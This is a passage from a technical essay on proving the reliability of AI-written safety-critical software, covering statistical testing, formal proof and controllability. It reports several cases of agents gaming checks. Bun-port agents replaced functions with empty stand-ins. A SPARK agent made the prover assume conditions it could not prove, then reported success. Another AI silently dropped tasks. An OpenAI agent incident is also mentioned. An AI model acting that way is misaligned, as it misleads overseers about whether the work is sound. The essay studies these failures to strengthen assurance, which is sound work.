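That fleet calculation comes from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), one of two papers from that year that made the limit widely known. The other, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system only just met this target, a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the average wait would still be 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely run more than ten.

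Finding and fixing faults during testing does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a curve to the fall in failure rate as programmers removed each bug, and extended it to the target. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

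Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months, compared with over a million years for a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second. They set this case aside because real-time control systems are rarely so slow. A pump's dose routine, however, runs only when someone programs an infusion. Supporting the first section's claim, that all but one infusion in a million stay within 5% of the programmed volume, takes about 3 million infusions without a failure at 95% confidence. At an hour each, that would take over 340 years on one real pump. A computer running only the dose calculation, ten times a second, would take three and a half days, but this wouldn't test the motor or the keypad.

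Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this change in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated test campaigns feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed ceiling of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply one to every system. ONR's ceiling is therefore a regulator's judgement about what anyone can justify, and does not follow from the formula.

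Others have questioned what the impossibility implies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, takes account of protection outside the software and of repairs after the first failures. If a separate flow sensor stopped 99 of every 100 wrong doses, the dose routine could fail once in 10,000 infusions and still leave only one wrong delivery in a million. Showing that the routine fails no more often than that, with 95% confidence, takes 30,000 clean tests instead of 3 million, provided the sensor does not fail on the same infusions as the routine.

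### Priors about the author

The bound does not include what an assessor knows about the author. Bayesian statistics can incorporate this knowledge as a prior, a probability the assessor assigns before testing.

Consider a program that is either free of faults or fails 429 times per million inputs. The number is the count of shared failures in the experiment with 48 coding agents, not any one program's failure rate, but 18 of the 48 programs had rates between 100 and 1,000 per million, so the size is realistic. If π is the prior probability that the program has no faults, then after n clean tests:

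P(fault-free) = π / (π + (1 − π) × 0.999571ⁿ)

With a prior of 0.5, 200 clean tests raise the probability only to 0.52, because the faulty program would also pass them 92% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability is 0.986. An assessor who knows enough about the author to start at 0.9 reaches 0.986 after about 4,900 tests, so that knowledge replaces about 5,100 tests. An assessor who starts at 0.1 needs about 5,100 more tests than one who starts at 0.5 to reach the same probability.

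Ron and colleagues' results offer a rough check on the even prior. Of the 48 programs that had passed 200 tests, 27 (56%) never failed in the next million, close to the 0.52 from the formula. Even those 27 may contain faults, since passing a million tests is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about three per million.

An author's past record could justify a higher prior. For an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight justify a probability of 0.9, and it takes 98 out of 98 to justify 0.99. Few companies have completed 98 comparable projects. A model can produce 98 comparable programs in an afternoon, but somebody then has to test each one to establish that it is reliable enough to count as a success.

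In the same experiment, OpenAI's Codex produced 11 of the 48 programs, and none of the 11 failed in a million inputs. Of the other agents' 37 programs, 16 had no failures. The rule would give the next Codex program a prior of 0.92. But anyone who picks out Codex after seeing the results has chosen the best of five agents. The 11 programs are also far from independent trials, because they answer one specification and come from related models.

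It is also unclear how much evidence a record on missile geometry provides about a dose routine. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether writing software for automatic landing is similar to writing software for flight controls, and point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between projects. The problem gets worse when the author is a model that the vendor replaces every few months. If a replacement means the assessor has to go back from 0.9 to 0.5, the developer needs those 5,100 tests after all.

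### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation above gives too high a probability that the program has no faults, because it assumes only two kinds of program are possible. A program that fails once in a million inputs would pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so an assessor who considers such programs likely should be less than 98.6% sure that this one has no faults. In general, the answer depends on how much probability the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify such a detailed opinion.

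*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then finds, among the priors that fit those statements, the one least favourable to the claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a basic version, in which the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding bound b.

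The least favourable prior is easy to work out. All the belief in good programs goes at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. All the remaining belief goes just above b, because programs there violate the claim but are the hardest to expose by testing. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table applies this to the claim that a program fails at most 100 times per million. Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the program has no faults, so ε is zero. The columns headed "429" keep the earlier assumption that a faulty program fails 429 times per million.

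| Clean tests | Prior 0.5, "429" | Prior 0.5, least favourable | Prior 0.9, "429" | Prior 0.9, least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| 46,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 | 0.999 |

After 10,000 tests, the assessor who began at 0.5 can defend a confidence of only 0.73. Reaching 0.99 takes 46,000 tests, almost exactly the number from the classical formula. An assessor who can defend a starting confidence of 0.9 needs about 24,000. Good evidence about the author can therefore cut the required testing by about half, even under the most pessimistic reading, but it can't replace testing.

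Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, which may be false if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao's work on independence models clusters with one extra number, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose a program fails on one demand in 1,000, but in bursts that last 100 demands on average. By their formula, it has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 consecutive tests. If the same number of failures were scattered at random, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

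Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor takes this possibility seriously and starts without enough confidence in the system, further clean tests eventually lower that confidence. This happens because a very long clean run becomes unlikely even for a good program with rare, scattered failures, while a bad program whose failures all come together could easily produce one. Testers can reduce the problem by restarting the software from a known state before each test and choosing each input independently. This is simple for a dose routine but much harder for a scheduling service that runs for months.

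### A true operational profile

The formula applies only if inputs are as common in testing as they are in use. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to estimate failure probability when the frequencies differ. It divides the inputs into classes, estimates the failure probability in each class as 1/(2 + t) after t clean tests, and weights the classes by their frequency in use. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 clean tests of the pump, all with volumes below 32.767 millilitres. The estimate is 0.1% for a neonatal ward that never programs more than that, and 2.6% for an adult ward where 5% of infusions exceed it. Nearly all of the adult ward's estimate comes from the untested class.

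The profile includes the date and the number of times the program has already run, as well as the values a nurse types. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. Another of their programs has a 16-bit counter and works 65,535 times before it fails. They conclude that statistical models of software failure rest on unwarranted assumptions and give overly optimistic predictions.

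Their examples are better evidence against careless sampling than against statistics, because a tester can set the simulated clock to random dates and the counter to random values. A dependency that nobody knows about is harder to test for. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had tried to avoid using satellite positioning and assured assessors that their software did not use it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. One customer's operating records may never contain this combination, while another customer's equipment may send it regularly.

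The unexplained date check from the earlier sections is a rare trigger of this kind. If it acts on only one day in the next ten years, two weeks of testing using the real date will almost certainly miss it. Running 10,000 tests on random dates in those ten years gives about a 94% chance of hitting that day at least once. A malicious author could defeat random testing by requiring both a certain date and a certain patient number.

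Such a trigger can also make a low average failure rate misleading. One failure in a billion demands is harmless enough if the failures are scattered, but not if every pump in the country fails on the same morning or an attacker can supply the triggering input at will. Statistical testing can therefore support a claim about accidental faults in ordinary use, but not a claim that nobody has hidden anything in the code.

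### A sound test oracle

Ladkin and Littlewood require a test oracle that catches every failure and raises no false alarms. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random is a limited problem, because the tester can compensate by running twice as many tests. An oracle that shares the program's misunderstanding is a far worse problem, because it will miss the resulting failures however many tests are run.

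Suppose an assessor starts by giving a program even odds of being correct, and that if the program is faulty, there is a 10% chance the test oracle shares its fault. However many tests the program passes, the probability that it is correct cannot exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Near that limit, a second oracle from an unrelated source would help more than another million tests.

Whoever writes an oracle also has to settle questions that the specification leaves open. Ron and colleagues' oracle was a Python program that they checked with 82 tests of their own. Some programs by Gemini, Google's model, measured an angle the other way round from the oracle. With exact arithmetic both methods give the same answer, but the specification required a comparison that ignores small differences, and the results differed in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues counted these differences as failures.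 On a medical device, someone would have to decide which reading was safe, because counting disagreements wouldn't show that.

### An unchanged program

A failure-free record applies to the version of the software that was tested. Daniels and Tudor write that the count must start again after any change, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. They add that a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing is not equivalent to one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults repaired, although neither has a known fault at the end. The repaired program's failures are evidence that more faults remain.

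A team that regenerates its program from a prompt for each release has to restart its count of failure-free tests each time. So does a hospital whose agent updates the scheduling service every night, if any of the changes could affect the function being tested. This matters less when tests are fast. At ten simulated tests a second, a team can run 288,000 in eight hours. If none fail, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 96,000. If each test takes an hour on a real device, ten devices can run only 80 tests in the same time, and the bound is about one in 27. Teams with slow tests can keep the critical routine fixed and separate from the parts that change, or use machine-checked proof.

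The same formula applies to an AI component such as a robot's image classifier, because the tester doesn't need to know how the component works. But a realistic sample of camera images is harder to collect than a sample of prescriptions, and testers have to restart the count of failure-free tests after each retraining.

### Ports and the Bun rewrite

Porting a program, which means translating it into another programming language, makes two of these conditions easier to meet. The old program or its test suite can serve as the oracle, and the old program's records show how people use it.

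The largest well-documented example is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 Claude sessions running at once, and he published the account in July. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Most of the time therefore went on making the new code compile and pass its tests.

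Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 checks. Two other Claude sessions reviewed each change and were told to find reasons it was wrong. When agents told to make the code compile began replacing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He merged the port once every test passed on all platforms. No tests had been skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were running.

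By July the team knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs a certain kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users receive. One of these checks contained a necessary update, so the update was missing from the users' version, though the developers' debug version still worked. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

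The 1,386,826 checks do not establish a limit on the failure rate in real use, because developers chose the cases by hand, many checks belonged to the same test, and the agents kept changing the code until it passed. If the checks had been random samples of real use, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about two per million. The formula requires fresh tests of the final version, which a team can provide by holding back a random set of cases that the agents never see.

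After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. The runs helped find faults, but they did not measure reliability either, because the fuzzer picks inputs that reach unexplored code rather than inputs users are likely to enter.

The team counted the 19 regressions itself, about two months after the merge and before the full release of version 1.4. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody has published how often people used the affected features. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the port since mid-June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". The new version fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. This is good evidence that agents can port a large program when it has a thorough test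 suite. It is weaker evidence about new programs, for which someone has to write the tests first.

A port can also copy the old program's mistakes. This one reproduced an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower filename limit made the error reachable. Comparing the new program with the old one would have missed the error, and might have flagged many of the 128 repairs as failures.

A manufacturer replacing an old dose routine could do better than Bun's team in one respect, by replaying 46,000 randomly chosen prescriptions from hospital records through both versions. If they always agree, it can claim with 99% confidence that they differ on at most one such prescription in 10,000. Salako and Zhao mention methods that let an assessor carry over part of the old system's record when there is evidence that the new one is no worse. But if the old routine overflows at 32.767 millilitres,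 the new one may too, and records from a neonatal ward would not reveal it because the doses are too small to reach that volume.

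## Machine-checked proof and the problem of the specification

Trying to prove the dose routine correct would expose the overflow above 32.767 millilitres, which a neonatal ward's records would never reveal. The engineer would state that the routine stores the volume the nurse entered, for every volume up to the keypad's limit of 1,000,000 microlitres. This is false from 32,768 microlitres upwards because a signed 16-bit integer can't hold numbers that large, so the proof would fail at the line that stores the volume.

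### What a proof establishes

A formal specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. A proof that program P is correct establishes that:

for every input x, if Pre(x) is true, then P finishes and Post(x, P(x)) is true

A test checks a program on one input, while a proof covers every input by reasoning about the code. Suppose a loop adds up the doses in a list. The proof shows that before each pass, the running total equals the sum of the doses read so far. When the loop ends, it has read every dose, so the total is right for a list of any length. Engineers call a statement that holds before every pass a loop invariant, and finding the right one is often the hardest part of a proof.

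Tools such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK turn a program and its specification into logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle instead check every step of a written proof with a small program called a kernel. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) favors Lean for proofs written by language models because its small, well-examined kernel decides whether a proof is valid, however strange the proof looks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) adds that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a Verus result is a solver's verdict that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

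Either kind of result depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. It also depends on the compiler translating the program faithfully and the processor carrying out the instructions as its manual describes.

### Why the author no longer matters

If those assumptions are true, an accepted proof is equally good evidence whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote it. The checker will reject every invalid proof, however many a model submits. Tests don't have this advantage, because a model can make the same mistake in its tests as in its program, and the tests can then pass. For the property proved, an assessor also doesn't need the prior about the author that the previous section used to decide how many tests to run.

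Machine-checked proof works only if the software's author can't change what the checker checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. When one agent could not prove some conditions, it inserted a command that makes the prover assume them, then reported success. Philipp found this in review and banned the practice. Agents then began to exclude whole pieces of code from proof, using a setting that also has legitimate uses, so he still relies on people to spot its misuse.

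Serbanuta and colleagues close most of these loopholes automatically. Their agents may write only the proof. The theorem must match the original byte for byte, and Lean must report that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But a checker can have bugs, and a model that makes thousands of attempts may be more likely than a person to hit one by chance. Rechecking an important proof with a second, separately written checker reduces that risk.

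### The sorting routine that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give an example of a specification that is too weak. A developer wants a routine that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no two items that could be out of order, so a proof that the program meets the specification is valid even though the program is useless.

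The missing condition is that every value must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. The table shows whether some possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] meet each of the two conditions.

| Output | In order? | Each value as often as in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No, one 3 is missing |
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

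For any list of numbers, only one output meets both conditions, so a proof of both rules out every wrong answer for every list. If the second condition said only that "the output contains the same values as the input", [1, 3] would pass even when the input repeated a 1 or a 3.

Even the full specification may be too weak for some uses. Suppose a pump sorts its alarms by priority and two have the same priority. Both conditions allow the routine to swap them. If nurses need to see the older alarm first, someone has to add that requirement.

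No verifier will detect that a condition is missing from the specification. Amster and colleagues' benchmark includes 182 small Dafny programs that all pass verification even though their formal contracts do not match their English descriptions.

### FORGE

Most companies that build safety-critical systems do not use Dafny or Lean. Wei and colleagues designed FORGE, a pipeline that checks a model's code with formal verifiers, so that developers and models could keep working in Java. It has seven phases:

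1. The team writes numbered requirements.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in five stages, from the overall structure down to the details. Automatic checks look for compiler errors, requirements without matching code, and forbidden language features.
3. A tool parses the Java into a structured model.
4. A second tool converts that model into a state machine, which lists the controller's modes and the events that switch between them.
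5. Templates turn the results into input for three verifiers.
6. Dafny checks each switch between modes against a contract. FDR4 searches for deadlocks and endless internal loops. Isabelle proves that certain conditions always remain true and that no mode lacks a possible next step. A final audit rejects empty claims, such as a condition that consists only of the word "True".
7. Each failure becomes a correction prompt for the next round.

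Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot (221 lines of Java), a safety controller for an underwater vehicle (613 lines) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (618 lines). They ran each case five times, and all 15 runs produced code that passed every verifier within three rounds. None of the 30 programs written in one attempt passed every verifier. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler errors and similar feedback but no verifier results, and every run ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

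The result of 0 out of 30 is less serious than it appears. All ten single-pass programs for the chemical robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a clash with a reserved word. One problem that only Isabelle detected was an empty final mode, which Wei and colleagues call benign in the Java program. The experiments are good evidence that verifier feedback gets code to pass the verifiers, but they don't show how many dangerous faults the feedback removes.

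FORGE also generates the Dafny contracts from the Java code. If the ground robot should turn 50 centimetres before an obstacle but the model writes 10, the contract would probably contain the same 10 and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check of requirements against code can find a missing implementation but not an incorrect one.

The Java must also avoid many common features, and all three test programs are small controllers that react to events. Nobody has proved that the extracted state machine behaves like the Java, and the tools have not gone through qualification. Wei and colleagues therefore offer FORGE's results as evidence for an assurance engineer to review.

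### How cheap proofs have become

Proof writing improved quickly in 2026. VeriContest is a benchmark of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) reported that the best model could write correct code for 97.51% of the problems but could prove only 13.82% of the solutions correct. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues announced proofs for all 1,007 problems, which they had restated as 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

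The two results are not directly comparable. The May models had one attempt at each proof, while Opus 5.5 was newer and could revise its work using Lean's error messages. But when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. Those proofs were public, so it may have seen some in training, but the 1,325 theorems had no earlier Lean proofs.

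*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar progress with EasyProver, an Amazon system built around Anthropic's Fable 5. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a new best result on a set of Dafny programs.

| Benchmark | What the system works on | Earlier result | Best result among these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
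| VeriContest | Contest solutions in Rust | 13.82% | 100% |
| VERINA | 189 programming tasks in Lean | 10.6–19.6% (general models) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 classical algorithms | 5.2–18.2% (general models) | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 conditions from industrial verification | At most 3.0% | 99.5% |
| DafnyBench | 782 Dafny programs | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs | None, as it is new | 52.7% |

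EasyProver's results on VERINA, AlgoVeri and NTP4VC include refutations, which are proofs that a statement is false. EasyProver refuted nine of the NTP4VC conditions. A refutation is useful because it means either the program or the specification needs correcting.

*Eureka* (2026) compares systems on VERINA. General models that submitted proofs without revising them proved less than a fifth of the tasks, even with 128 attempts at each, while every agent system that used Lean's feedback to revise its proofs proved at least 84.7%.

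Machine-checked mathematics is further evidence that proofs have become easier to produce. EasyProver also proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and 669 of 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam, a competition for university students. Yet it proved only about half of the AEGIS statements, which Ganguly and colleagues generated because the older benchmarks had become too easy. A proof about a Rust program that uses 32-bit integers must also rule out overflow at every step, because those integers, unlike integers in mathematics, can't grow without limit.

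This probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 proved all the VeriContest theorems, which also concern Rust translated into Lean. Experts had reviewed the specifications those theorems came from, and each agent had up to three hours. EasyProver had 30 minutes per statement, and a model had written the statements, so some that EasyProver failed to prove may be false.

A bigger difference between mathematics and software is where the statement to be proved comes from. An Olympiad problem is a few lines long, and thousands of people have read it. A hospital's scheduling service has no such statement until someone writes one, and it may be very long. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far their result carries over to customers' code, whose specifications they have to write from scratch. *AutoSpec* (2026) says that existing benchmarks do not systematically test agents on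 real programs translated mechanically into a proof language. Some benchmarks use a model to translate the programs instead, which may change their meaning.

Philipp's project is closer to ordinary development. It contains about 77,700 lines, nearly all written by agents, and includes encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging program. The prover established 49,280 conditions. He reports spending about six hours supervising work on one encryption scheme, whereas a junior developer needed six weeks for similar work. He estimates that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less effort than proof by hand, though this rests on a single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it cannot crash from errors such as overflow. Only a few parts, including the AES encryption code, are proved to compute the right result.

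### When a model writes the specification

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured the benefit of a good specification. They built formal specifications for all 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the problems with different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover three verification tools.

| What the agent received | Problems fixed, according to hidden tests |
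|---|---|
| The problem report only | 85.0% |
| The report, a verifier and an instruction to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the functions to change | 88.2% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Giving the agent a correct specification raised its success rate by about ten percentage points, roughly three of which came from information about where to make the change. The agent did no better when it wrote its own specification. It easily proved its code correct against that specification, but the specification was often wrong.

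The ten points may overstate what a development team would gain. Ma and colleagues' pipeline had access to the accepted fix and the hidden tests when it wrote the correct specifications. They screened the results for leaked answers, but a team starting from a vague problem report would have neither the fix nor the tests.

When Ma and colleagues had other models audit specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote from the report and the code, only 56% passed. The most common problem, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out part of the required behaviour. Specifications were much less often too weak for the functions they did cover. If a repair affects both how a pump saves a dose and how it displays one, the model may specify the saving correctly but omit the display, and the proof will then succeed even if the display is wrong.

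A banking case study, *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), reports a similar problem. Its author reviewed specifications instead of reading the code, and relied partly on a proof that transfers never create or destroy money. Once the specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without saying so. That proof would not reveal every such omission, because the total stays the same even if a payment goes to the wrong person.

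Programs can also pass verification at a high rate even when most of them lack a useful specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The proofs showed that those programs would finish and avoid certain errors, but not that they would return the right answer. The cause may be the earlier method's example prompt, which also had no postcondition.

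Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.82% on another. Errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. But on the second benchmark, they also compared the specifications with the original task. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 met every requirement.

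Developers can test a specification before relying on it by running the postcondition on answers they know to be right or wrong. The sorting specification that checks only order would accept the output [ ] for the input [3, 1, 3], which exposes the missing condition. Serbanuta and colleagues used examples from the benchmark to check 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications this way, and used reviews for most of the rest.

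Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the formal contract into English without access to the original requirement. For the order-only contract, it might write "returns a list in increasing order". The second looks for differences between this translation and the requirement. On the Dafny examples, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the good contracts. But these were textbook programs, most of them with planted errors. With the strongest model they tried, claimcheck also did no better than showing one model both texts.

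A person who knows the application should still approve the specification, because a model that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in the specification as easily as in its tests. The two sorting conditions take a minute to read, but a specification of several hundred pages could overwhelm a reviewer just as 40,000 lines of code would.

### What lies outside the proof

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification secures what people need. The software on the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 would have passed such a check, because it delayed braking after touchdown exactly as its specification required.

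Philipp's agents made two mistakes of this kind. One routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Official test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In another program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. The prover accepted the code because nobody had specified the order of the fields as a property to prove. The first exchange of messages with OpenSSH, a widely used program, appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed.

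Researchers knew about this problem before models wrote proofs. In 2017 Fonseca and others examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, and found over a dozen bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) places these bugs in the formal specifications and proofs rather than in the protocols the systems implemented. Fonseca and others traced most of them to mistaken assumptions about the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. They found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, so the proofs had held for what they covered.

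A proof about a program's output also doesn't show how long the program takes to run. A routine that calculates the correct dose is still dangerous if it finishes after the pump has started, and a correct encryption routine can leak its key if some keys take slightly longer to process than others. Philipp's proofs could not rule out such leaks, so he checked for them by measurement. He also used an ordinary compiler, which could introduce an error into code that he had proved correct.

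Hardware can fail as well. Radiation may flip a bit in the pump's memory, or a worn motor may deliver less than the software commands. And if a nurse types 40 instead of 4.0, the proved routine will deliver 40 millilitres. Designers can specify that the pump must require the nurse to confirm unusual volumes, and prove that it does, but they need to study nurses at work to learn whether anyone reads the message.

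An AI component such as a robot's image classifier rarely has a full specification to prove it against, but engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around it, such as that the robot never exceeds a certain speed, whatever the classifier outputs.

### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

Aviation has accepted proof as a substitute for some tests since 2011, when DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, came out alongside the main standard, DO-178C. DO-333 lets a developer meet some of the main standard's objectives by formal analysis instead of review or testing, but it does not lower the objectives.

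For the cargo-hold smoke detector, one low-level requirement might be that the software reports a sensor fault after three failed attempts to read the sensor. A conventional team would test this with chosen sequences of good and failed readings. Under DO-333, the team could instead prove that the software meets the requirement for every possible sequence, and leave out those tests.

The team must use a sound method and a formal notation with a precise meaning, and it must justify every assumption. If it proves a property of the source code, it must also show that the compiler has preserved that property in the program that runs on the aircraft. The team must still run some tests on the real hardware, because only these can show, for example, that the alarm sounds within ten seconds when the processor is also handling other work.

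Structural coverage measures which lines of code the tests reach, so a team that uses proof instead of tests can't measure it. DO-333 instead requires the team to show that it has fully verified each requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or code without a purpose. "Complete" means, among other things, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The order-only sorting specification would fail this check because it allows many outputs for [3, 1, 3]. The check could also reveal a fallback that reuses the last good reading, since the team would have to state what the detector should do when the sensor stops responding.

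When a model writes the proof, a team that relies on the checker's result has to qualify the checker but not the model. The exemption described in the first section applies to the model because the checker verifies everything it submits. Using the checker does not exempt a model that writes the requirements, so people still have to review those requirements against what the aircraft needs.

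## Showing that software can be controlled

Even a dose routine that has been proved correct will deliver too much if a nurse types 40 millilitres instead of 4.0 and confirms it. Whether the patient is harmed then depends on how soon someone notices and what they can do about it. People need several separate abilities to control software, and a system may give them some without the others. Developers sometimes call a system controllable because it has a stop button or keeps logs, but these provide only some of those abilities. A safety case can make a claim about each ability, with a test that the system could fail.

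| Claim | A possible test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can see the state | Cause failures in a simulator without warning the staff | Share of failures they notice, and how long it takes |
| Limits hold | Make the main program demand forbidden outputs | How many get through, and the largest overshoot |
| A stop command works in time | Press stop at random moments, including when the processor is overloaded | Longest time to reach the safe state |
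| A safe state exists | Hold the system there under the worst conditions of use | How long it can stay there without harm |
| Changes can be rolled back | Restore the old version after the new one has handled a day's data | Time to restore, and records lost or wrong |
| Someone can diagnose and repair the code | Plant faults in a copy and give it to the maintenance team | Time to locate each fault, and share of repairs that break something else |

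OpenAI's published times for an incident with one of its own agents show that a company can detect a problem much faster than it stops it. An automatic system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to the account linked in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, METR, 2026). The run ended two and a half hours after that. The times don't show whether staff needed the interval to decide or had trouble stopping the run, and each problem would need a different remedy. A company with this record could truthfully claim fast detection even though it was slow to stop the run.

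In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, "controllability" has a different meaning. It is an estimate of how likely the driver or someone nearby is to avoid harm after a failure. The worst class, C3, covers situations in which fewer than 90% of drivers could usually avoid harm. Engineers combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to set the integrity level. A car might get a good controllability rating because any driver can brake when the cruise control fails, even if nobody at the manufacturer could find the fault or undo the update that caused it.

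### A small monitor and a simple fallback

Limits can hold even if nobody understands the program they apply to. One way to arrange this is a run-time monitor, a small separate program that checks the main program's effects while it runs and takes over if they leave a safe range. In the infusion pump, it could work like this:

1. The monitor reads the programmed volume straight from the keypad and the delivered volume from a flow sensor. It uses no number that the dose routine has calculated.
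2. Ten times a second, it checks whether the pump has delivered more than the programmed volume plus a small margin.
3. After three readings in a row above that limit, it cuts the power to the motor and sounds an alarm.
4. The motor stays off until a nurse resets the pump.

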